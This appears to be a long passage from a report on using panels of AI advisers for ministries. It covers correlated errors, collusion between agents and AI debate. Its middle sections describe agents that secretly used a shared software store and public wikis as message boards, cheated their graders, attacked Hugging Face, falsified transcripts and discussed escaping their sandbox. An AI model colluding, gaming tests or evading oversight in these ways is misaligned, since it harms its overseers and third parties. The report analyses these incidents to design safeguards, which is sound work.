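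At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively have the answer but no vote recovers it. Even if at least one adviser on a panel is right on nearly every question, a minister still needs a way to tell which one is right each time.

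The hardest legal questions also show that shared errors have different causes. Some questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and others depended on rulings too recent to be in their training data. A ministry could fix both problems by supplying the missing documents. The models' tendency to choose a definite, plausible answer over one such as "none of the above" would be harder to fix.

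### Separate votes and discussion

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) compared voting with deliberation among AI models. (In prediction markets, an "oracle" is whatever decides how a bet settles.) Three models read the same news sources and judged how 1,189 bets on politics, sport, business and other subjects had turned out. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Voting could have reached about 91% if the models' errors had been independent. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

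One bet concerned whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law in the United States would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was yes. All three models found sources implying cuts of about $825 billion, but they answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. They all made the same mistake of interpreting the evidence too cautiously.

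When the models read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers, accuracy was only about 76%. Kota blames confident models for talking others out of correct answers, but the records do not support this. During deliberation, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The gap in accuracy between the two trials seems to have existed before any discussion began. When all three models agreed in the first round of the deliberation trial, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the trial with separate votes. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that deliberation itself lowered accuracy. Kota also names one of the three models differently in the text and in the results.

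It does show that agreement between correlated advisers is still informative. When the advisers voted separately, unanimous answers were right 88% of the time and split decisions only 58%. Unanimous answers given with high confidence were right 98% of the time, and these covered almost half of the questions. A ministry could reasonably call in its engineers when the advisers disagree, as long as it did not treat agreement as a reason to leave them out.

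### From quiz questions to policy advice

Most of these tasks have short answers that someone can mark right or wrong. The minister's question about the grid is open-ended, so an adviser has to decide which dangers to mention and how much weight to give each. Shared errors could be rarer in such advice, because there are more ways to be wrong, or they could be harder to spot.

The results on more open tasks are not reassuring. In the Colombian test, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers, although the best had scored 0.905 on multiple choice. When Chen asked models graduate-level science questions without listing possible answers, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, which resemble the forecasts a ministry might want. Different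 models' errors correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

Many policy questions have no agreed answer. On these, researchers can measure whether models lean the same way, but agreement alone does not show whether the models are right or share a mistake.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on whether a state should escalate a crisis. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. No pair differed on whether a state without nuclear weapons should pursue them, and every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. The developers' countries did not explain the pattern,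 since the most and least escalatory models were both Chinese.

Some of the disagreement was noise. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. If the minister's five advisers split three to two, the split may reflect only random variation in one adviser's answers. Asking each adviser several times before comparing them would separate its steady view from this variation.

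Longer simulations suggest that models differ in style but overlook the same options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude escalated steadily but never started an all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 was passive until a deadline approached and then struck hard, and Gemini was erratic. None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. A panel of these three would have looked diverse to a president but would never have suggested a concession. However, the models were playing to win and might have advised someone else differently. When Jensen and colleagues asked mostly different versions of the models single questions, fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, whereas each model in Payne's games used at least tactical ones in most of its matches.

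Earlier tests also gave mixed results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes war games among invented countries in which every model tested tended to escalate. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports clear differences between models on escalation and intervention. It also reports that models tended to recommend milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

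Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, had six models take part in four crisis exercises that groups of students had already played. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' choices agreed at 0.41, and adding the students' choices lowered this only to 0.39. The models' choices diverged in the second round as the crises developed, but their justifications stayed similar. All six stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk, and seldom reasoned about how an adversary might exploit them. A minister reading five such opinions might get different recommendations that rest on the same unexamined premise.

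Domestic policy shows a similar mixture. For *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. All four gave pensions far less than governments do (about 15% on average, instead of 40–45%) and gave housing about four times its real share. The researchers suggest that the models reflect what people talk about rather than what governments spend. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the models also had to fund education and justice, and the real shares leave almost no room for either. Despite their common leaning, the models differed widely. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. The study collected only 48 budgets, which is enough to establish the broad pattern but not much detail.

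Models from different companies may also share political leanings. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that most commercial models lean left on tests of political orientation. A government that bought models from five companies could still receive advice that favours one side.

### Making mistakes less alike

Buying from different suppliers does less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answers. By one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but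 the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By a second method, that share rose slightly.

The definition of φ explains why. Rearranged, it gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Reducing φ shrinks only the second term, while making the advisers more accurate usually shrinks both. Two advisers that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a φ of 0.39, are wrong together on about 10% of questions. Two that are each wrong 5% of the time, with a φ of 0.6, are wrong together on about 3%. Accurate advisers with similar blind spots can therefore be safer than weaker advisers with different ones. But when they are wrong together, neither will object to the mistake.

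A ministry does better to choose AI advisers by measuring their errors than by looking at who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares panels chosen for diversity with panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but only by about 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction came on a very hard test, where the diverse panels also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. This may be a good trade-off for a decision like the grid connection, because the minister can investigate a disagreement but has no warning when advisers make the same mistake.

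If several advisers come from one family, the ministry can give that family a single vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) sets out when this helps: errors must overlap more within families than between them, each family must be right more than half the time, and some families must be larger than others.

Different training data might do more, but these studies compare existing models and do not test this directly. Developers of the leading models seldom disclose their training data, so a ministry could not easily check a supplier's claim that its data is different. Kohli calculates that halving the average φ of the nine-model panel to 0.20 would raise its effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. It is not yet known whether different designs or specialist training can achieve that.

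The ministry has more control over what information its advisers receive and which methods they use. It could give some advisers the company's test results and others the records of past blackouts, so that one misleading file does not reach them all. It could also run a conventional power-flow simulation alongside the language models. The simulation is not trained on the engineering literature and cannot inherit its omissions, though it will make errors of its own if someone enters the wrong capacity for a line. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to assume that any two methods are independent before somebody has compared their failures.

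The most familiar way to add a different kind of judgment is to include people on the panel. Suppose the five AI advisers have a φ of 0.39 with one another, and an equally accurate engineer has a φ of only 0.1 with each of them. Adding the engineer raises the panel from 1.95 effective votes to 2.43, whereas adding a sixth AI adviser like the others raises it only to 2.03. The 0.1 is invented, and the studies of AI panels do not give a real figure. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4 and 6 effective votes, but the estimate comes from simulated draws on the pooled labels. This method treats people as interchangeable and measures their accuracy against their own majority. Engineers who learned from the same books as the advisers may have the same gaps in their knowledge, and an engineer who reads the panel's advice before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

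### What measurement would settle the matter

To find out whether its own panel is worth having, the ministry would need several hundred questions of the kind it asks, with outcomes that became known only after the advisers' training ended. Each adviser would answer alone, from the documents it would receive in practice. The ministry would then count how often the majority was wrong, how often a unanimous answer was wrong and how often every adviser was wrong. It would compare these results with those of a single adviser and a group of its own engineers. To make the comparison fair, it would have to choose the single adviser using a separate set of questions.

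The error rate of unanimous answers matters most because the minister is most likely to accept those without further checks. If 300 unanimous answers contained no mistakes, the ministry could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. A panel like the correlated one in the first table would make about 39 mistakes in 300 unanimous answers. Such a panel agrees on about 59% of questions, so the test would need roughly 500 questions to produce that many. There are enough records of transformer failures for this, but too few of national blackouts, and good results on transformers might not carry over to a rare failure of the whole grid.

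A partial check is possible even where no outcomes exist. Gorbett and colleagues give models two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its reverse, and present each statement separately. If two models both accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, and this is clear even without knowing which statement is false. The ministry could ask its advisers in separate sessions whether a line would stay within its limit in a heatwave and whether it would exceed the limit. The test misses any error that the advisers make consistently, because it can't distinguish two advisers that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two that are right.

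For choices about values, such as how to divide a budget, it is useful to compare the models with people. Researchers could give the same cases to a broad range of human experts and see which of their recommendations and arguments never appear in the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues list such a human baseline as future work.

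## Do systems that are kept apart stay apart?

Separation cannot stop advisers from making the same mistakes, but it should stop them from conferring. In 2026, two large groups of AI agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to prevent it. The agents used software tools to work through tasks on their own, in some cases for days.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three did part of the work inside OpenAI.

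Each agent ran in its own closed environment and had to break into one program through one particular weakness. The test designers estimated that this was impossible for 30–40% of the programs, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents fetched software from the same internal store, and Wijk and colleagues note that this kind of store is not built to hide one user's activity from another. One agent realised it could leave messages there and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

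By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They had soon learned how to produce a passing answer for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They therefore tried to find out how the grader worked, and some looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined in attacking the company, and the attack reached private records. A few agents coordinated it and assigned work to the others.

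Some agents ran experiments that brought them no benefit and would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Another proposed a similar experiment but abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its score was too high. Drexler's argument relies on advisers putting their own rewards ahead of the group's, as the second agent did, but many of the agents in July did not.

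OpenAI had also tried to clear the channel beforehand by switching to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left there in June. About a day after the tests restarted, agents had set up two new boards, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. Similarly, a ministry that erases its advisers' memories removes any record of an agreement, but not the tendencies that led to it. Advisers on separate computers may still share a document store, a search tool or a software supplier, any of which could carry messages.

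### One refusal, one veto and no alarm

In Drexler's scheme, a plot can fail if one member exposes it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person. Between three and six agents considered doing so, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

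Some agents objected to what the others were doing. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, but the attack went on without it. In another case, an agent asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

The veto worked because the first agent had made its plan depend on consent, whereas the attack needed only enough willing participants. This supports Drexler's advice to arrange things so that a plot fails unless everyone joins. But the veto was only a custom among the agents. Another agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came, so a ministry would have to build the veto into its own procedure.

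If every agent that considered alerting a person had done so, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the agents would have sent an alert. At that rate, if agents acted independently, a group of 1,200 would very likely produce at least one alert, while a panel of five would have only about a 1–2% chance of producing any.

These rates come from conditions that favoured collusion. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model. They could talk freely for days, and nobody had given them a way to report or a reward for reporting. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. The incident therefore does not test the arrangement Drexler recommends, but it does show that a developer can wrongly believe it has cut off communication, and that having many agents does not guarantee that one will defect.

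### Messages on a public wiki

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises a second case, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported in September 2026. The agents were taking a test of web research. OpenAI had meant to let them read the internet but not write on it. They found they could edit public wikis, and used them for weeks to help each other with the test.

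Agents made about 17,000 edits to a German wiki in May and June. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they posted under 3,700 names they had given themselves, although one agent could have used several. The agents shared test answers and discussed how to escape their restrictions. Von Arx and her colleagues reconstructed the events from the posts and acknowledge gaps in their account. They believe the case is unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

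People outside OpenAI made the case public. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Volunteers then found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A ministry that buys AI advisers from a company may likewise not hear about such incidents unless the contract requires the company to report them.

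The wiki case matters most for advisers with internet access. An adviser on the power grid might need to look up maintenance reports or weather records. If it can also change a web page, it can leave a note for another adviser. The ministry could avoid this by giving each adviser an offline copy of the documents it needs, though the information would be less recent.

### Does collusion grow with the number of copies?

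Nobody can rerun the two incidents with more or fewer agents, so Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a small quiz game based on the wiki case. Copies of one model answer the same four questions, and each copy's private notes contain only half the answers. The copies can all write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's note only by choosing the same page title. The instructions forbid sharing answers and do not mention that the other players are copies.

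The answers are random numbers, so a copy cannot have learned the missing ones in training. The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies get right after reading another copy's note. The average rate across five models rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 93%.

The rule against sharing did not reliably prevent collusion. Tan and colleagues tested 14 models in groups of 16 copies, with and without the rule. The rule reduced collusion in eight models, made no clear difference in four and increased it in two. Even with the rule, one model colluded on 73% of its chances and another on 62%. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so on 55% of its chances without it. More capable models did not collude more, so a ministry cannot predict from an adviser's general ability whether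 it will collude.

#### Mixing two models

Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the weighted average of the two models' separate groups, because different models tend to choose different titles. Two copies of the model Gemma 3 27B chose the same title 64% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so 30% of the time. One copy of each matched only about 5% of the time. If a share x of the group is Gemma, two members picked at random choose the same title with probability

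(1 − x)² × 0.30 + 2x(1 − x) × 0.054 + x² × 0.64

For an even mix this is about 0.26, compared with an average of 0.47 for the two separate groups. The actual collusion rate in even mixes was below the average by 15 percentage points with 4 agents, 11 with 8 and 6 with 16.

This supports Drexler's case for different advisers and is relevant to Bostrom's comparison of oracles, which assumes that systems unable to confer will rarely choose the same lie. If choosing a lie is anything like choosing a title, copies of one model may often pick the same lie, while different models rarely will. But an even mix of 16 agents from two models colluded about as often as 16 copies of Qwen3-8B, the less collusive of the two.

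#### When one partner is enough

The results on numbers do not count against Drexler, because the game rewards a different kind of collusion. A copy that needs an answer succeeds if any one of the others has left it in the right place. A plot to hide a flaw in the grid model may need every adviser to stay silent. Suppose each of the other agents independently has a 10% chance of leaving a useful note in the quiz, or a 10% chance of exposing the plot on the panel:

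| Other agents | At least one leaves a useful note | None exposes the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |

Adding agents makes collusion easier when only some of them need to take part, and harder when all of them do. Tan and colleagues cite other research in which larger groups coordinated less well when every agent had to choose the same target at once. Their own game does not test collusion that requires every agent.

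It does cast doubt on the calculation's assumption that each agent's probability stays the same as the group grows. In groups of up to 16, the collusion rate was close to what the behaviour of pairs predicted. In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted. Some copies of Gemma, for example, were more likely to share an answer after seeing that many others had done so. When the researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a game with 64 players, the share that posted their answers rose from 20% to 63%.

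An agent in the July incident reasoned in a similar way: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An adviser that would expose a plot when acting alone might therefore join one already under way. Collecting sealed answers keeps advisers from seeing such examples. But the quiz is a single artificial task, and Tan and colleagues ran the large groups only with fairly small open models.

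### Looking for collusion in words and actions

A ministry that cannot rule out contact between its advisers could try to detect collusion. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to do this on teams of agents that had to cooperate on tasks such as dividing up software jobs or moving hospital patients. They gave two members of each team a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and measured whether the pair gained at the others' expense.

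The measure uses regret, which is how much more an agent could have scored by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the other agents each missed out on three points and the pair missed out on one point each, the pair's advantage is two.

Adding the private channel increased this advantage in 11 of 19 models. An AI judge that read the messages found a clear increase in collusion in only two. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents may collude in their actions while their conversation looks innocent. The evidence for this is weak, because even if the channel made no difference, random variation would raise the advantage in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair another way to communicate, which could have helped them without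 any collusion.

The evidence is stronger when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The advantage then rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Some agents also used their messages to plan collusion but then took ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Officials who only read messages could therefore raise false alarms, and they could also miss real collusion.

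Two safeguards, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, reduced collusion significantly. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. On a panel, the adviser that summarises the others' opinions for the minister might have similar influence, so the ministry should check its work especially carefully.

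The method is harder to apply to a real panel because a minister, unlike Nakamura and colleagues, does not know which agents might be colluding or what the best result for the team would be. The records may also be unreliable. In the July incident, about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small tests, aimed at a grader the agents imagined rather than at people. A ministry should store its records where the advisers cannot change them.

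### When a group counts as one agent

One worry about collusion is that several harmless advisers could together behave like a single system with a harmful goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if people can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Under this definition, the members do not have to share that goal or know about it.

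The first example is a common design in machine learning. One part learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and another learns to choose actions that the first rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a system that does.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as one agent with the goal of maximising

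U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences. When countries adopted the median vote, the predictions had 89% less error than simply assuming that nothing would change. Under a more elaborate voting scheme designed to make honest voting worthwhile, they had 95% less. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than assuming no change.

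The same citizens can behave more or less like one agent, depending on how their country combines their votes. A panel that votes may also behave like one agent, which is harmless if its apparent goal is to answer accurately. A ministry could check whether its panel's past advice is better predicted by that goal or by the goal of giving AI systems wider access to infrastructure. If wider access is the better predictor, the ministry should investigate, even if no single adviser looks suspicious. This would not prove collusion, because the advisers could all have learned the same bias from shared training data. The idea is also untested on panels of language models.

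### Safeguards from human institutions

Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody becomes too close to the companies they supervise. Idowu and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI systems by changing the model versions, the groups they work in and the systems that oversee them. Rotation helps with people because a new official usually has different loyalties, but a new copy of the same model may have the same loyalties as the copy it replaces.

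In the July incident, for example, a newcomer arrived ten hours after the first agent set up the message board, with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer then organised the work of hundreds of agents. A ministry that wants to benefit from rotation should replace an adviser with a different model and keep the old adviser's notes away from the new one.

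Another safeguard is to separate overseers from operators. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for an agent's performance should not decide what counts as a sign of collusion, and that outside auditors should also review the system. In the grid case, the officials who want the connection approved should not be able to dismiss warnings about the panel. This is relatively easy to adopt because it depends on how the ministry organises its staff. It does not help if the overseers are AI systems that share the advisers' tendencies.

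Penalties are harder to transfer to panels of advisers. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to collude, but did so much less when they faced a large penalty for charging above the market average. That penalty was simple to apply because the programs' prices were visible. The ministry may not be able to tell whether its advisers colluded, or which one started it. Five advisers might give the same opinion on the grid because they colluded, because they learned from the same textbooks or because the opinion is true. A supplier could also avoid a ban by changing a model slightly and selling it under a new name.

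Limits on communication can also make it harder for an agent to report collusion. A ministry that blocks contact between advisers can avoid this conflict at little cost by giving each one a private way to reach a named official and clear instructions on what to report. The agents in July had no such route, so we cannot infer from their silence how often advisers would use one.

### The cost of keeping advisers apart

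Separation also makes it harder for AI systems to cooperate on legitimate work. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The teams achieved worse results for the group in all four settings, which covered 77 scenarios.

In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could talk and 7% when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

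Blocking messages between agents did less harm in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. For four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could. But these agents could still read shared patient notes, so they were not fully separate.

Dividing up information also made teams in the clinic less successful. When patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams using GPT-5.6-sol handled 92.8% of cases successfully, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts came in over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's was still 92.6%.

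Giving advisers different documents to make their errors less alike can leave each of them without the facts it needs to recognize a risk. Suppose one adviser reads that a power line overheats in summer, and another reads that the company's model sends more electricity through that line in hot weather. Each fact seems minor alone, so both advisers approve the connection. An official could share each adviser's facts with the other, but not its recommendation, before asking for final answers. That would reopen a narrow channel between the advisers, so the official would have to check what went through it.

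Identical agents that cannot see each other's choices may also duplicate work. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine such agents had to choose between two places that could complete their jobs. When they all chose the same place, the other stood idle and the group completed fewer jobs than it could have. Five separate critics of the grid plan might similarly all examine the control software and ignore the power lines. The ministry can prevent this by assigning each critic a different part of the plan, without letting them talk to each other.

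These drawbacks will probably be smaller for a panel that votes. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents whose users had competing requests, whereas five advisers answering the same question for one minister do not compete for anything. A panel that divides the work between a proposer, a critic and a monitor is closer to the teams in the study, because each member may rely on another to act.

### Testing a real panel

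The agents in the two incidents had software tools, long tasks and a score to improve. An adviser that answers one question without tools and then loses its memory has far fewer ways to contact another adviser. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether such advisers would all hide the same flaw without communicating. They are more relevant to advisers that search the web, keep notes or use a shared document store. A ministry could also recreate some of the pressure that led agents to cheat by demanding a definite answer to a question the evidence cannot settle.

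To test its own panel, the ministry could give the advisers a realistic application in which testers have planted a serious flaw. The testers would tell every adviser that it will score higher if the panel approves the application, and would give each one a private way to report the flaw to an official. They would first run each adviser alone many times to measure how often it fails to report the flaw.

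If each of five advisers stays silent in 80% of trials and they choose independently, all five should stay silent together in about a third of trials. If they all stayed silent in 60 trials out of 100, the difference would be too large to be chance. The testers could then repeat the trials with and without a hidden channel that the advisers might discover and the testers could read. If the extra silence appeared only when the channel existed, that would suggest the advisers were communicating. If it appeared without the channel, that would show the advisers tend to make the same choice anyway.

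The testers should also compare copies of one model with models from different suppliers, and panels of five with panels of twenty. Unlike the quiz game, these comparisons would test Drexler's claim that a plot becomes harder to sustain when more advisers have to stay silent. Starting with pairs would save money, since the behaviour of pairs in the quiz predicted that of groups of up to 16 fairly well, but the testers would still need to test the full panel.

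The main difficulty is that an adviser may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic for this reason but did not measure whether the agents recognised them as tests. The ministry could reduce the problem by mixing a few planted cases into the panel's ordinary work over several months, as long as officials made sure nobody acted on the advice in those cases.

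## Can people tell which adviser is right?

Advisers that stay separate and make different mistakes will sometimes disagree, and the minister then has to decide which one to believe. One proposal is to let the advisers argue in front of the minister, and another is just to show the minister all their opinions. Researchers have tested both on ordinary people, but rarely on officials.

### How a debate works

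Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two AI systems in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. On the grid question it might go like this:

1. The minister asks two advisers whether the company's model is safe to connect. Adviser A says yes and adviser B says no.
2. B gives a reason. In a heatwave, the model would send too much electricity through the northern line.
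3. A attacks the weakest part of that reason by pointing out that the line has an automatic cut-off.
4. B attacks the weakest part of the reply. The cut-off takes two minutes to act, and a test report shows the line overheating in 90 seconds.
5. They continue until neither has anything to add, and the minister picks a winner.

In a debate, one adviser's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing the other's errors. Hudson's joint scoring also makes advisers compete, but it picks the winner from the eventual outcome. Because a judge picks the winner of a debate, debate can also be used for questions whose outcomes come too late to score.

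The minister hears only one of the thousands of lines of argument about the grid. Irving and colleagues think that can be enough if both advisers are skilled, because each makes its best point at every turn. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI systems. If people judged many debates and rewarded the winners, the systems might learn that false answers lose, and could later answer honestly without a debate. A ministry could also hold live debates, as researchers did in most of the experiments with people.

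### Why honesty might win

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A dishonest adviser has to keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw.

Suppose adviser A claims that an hour-by-hour simulation of the power grid over the coming year ends without an overload, and adviser B disagrees. The engineers don't have time to check all 8,760 hours. They ask A for the state of the grid at mid-year, and B says which half of the year contains the error. A then gives the state halfway through that half, and so on. After 14 rounds the advisers disagree about a single hour, which an engineer can check.

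Irving and colleagues express the general idea in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let q be the question, x the argument for "yes", y the reply and H the judge's verdict. A lone adviser needs only an x that persuades the judge. In a two-step debate, the adviser needs an x that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = yes

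Each further exchange adds another step to the formula. With enough steps, a judge limited to quick calculations could in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, because real systems will not argue perfectly.

The year-long simulation also shows two weaknesses of the original theory. Two honest runs can differ if the simulation includes random weather, and B has to be able to compute the whole simulation to know where A went wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules that allow for chance and require far less computation from the honest side.

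In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two competing AI systems. With six pixels, the competition raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The systems could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. A grid debate also needs evidence that the advisers can't falsify, such as a test report that the ministry obtained itself. Debating a report is useless if the minister can't see it and has only A's and B's descriptions of it.

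### False arguments that are too long to check

The main objection to debate came from trials in 2020, in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters defending a wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that the honest side had no short way to rebut. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

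Even an expert adviser may be unable to show where another adviser's argument goes wrong. Suppose a dishonest adviser claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the thousand claims is false. But finding a false claim would mean factoring the number, which no published method can do quickly at that size. An honest adviser would therefore know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the mistake, and the dishonest adviser may not know where it is either.

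Similarly, an adviser could split its safety case for the grid into 200 calculations, one of them wrong. If the engineers have time to check only ten and nobody can tell them where to look, they have a 5% chance of finding the error. A judge who treats an argument as sound until someone names its flaw would usually side with the wrong adviser.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a remedy in which the second adviser estimates how likely each step is to be right, without having to name the flaw. If it gives each of the 200 calculations a 99.5% chance, its estimates imply about one error in total, which is reason enough to doubt the conclusion. If its opponent can't locate the error either, the opponent can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong. The result is theoretical, and a minister might find it hard to reject a plan when every step is rated 99.5%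 likely to be right.

### Judges who lack information

Debate has worked best when the advisers could read something that the judge could not. In early trials with people, judges answered questions about long short stories and could read part of the story themselves. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates of one or two turns did not make these judges significantly more accurate. In the 2023 study, judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted from the story, and they could ask questions for as long as they liked. Debate then helped more than a single adviser did.

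In 2024 Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters. Debate helped human judges who couldn't see the text, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. That is encouraging for the minister, because skill at arguing could have helped the dishonest side just as much.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 judges with strong prior opinions, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges evaluated factual claims, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Either copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated each claim, or a single copy with the same access argued for one side. The single copy defended the false side about half the time.

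Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After hearing a lone adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time, slightly less often than before. In 140 sessions, a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and in about half of these the judge gave up the right answer. Debate had a clear advantage among judges who accepted the consensus, but among sceptics the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

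### Judges who lack knowledge or skill

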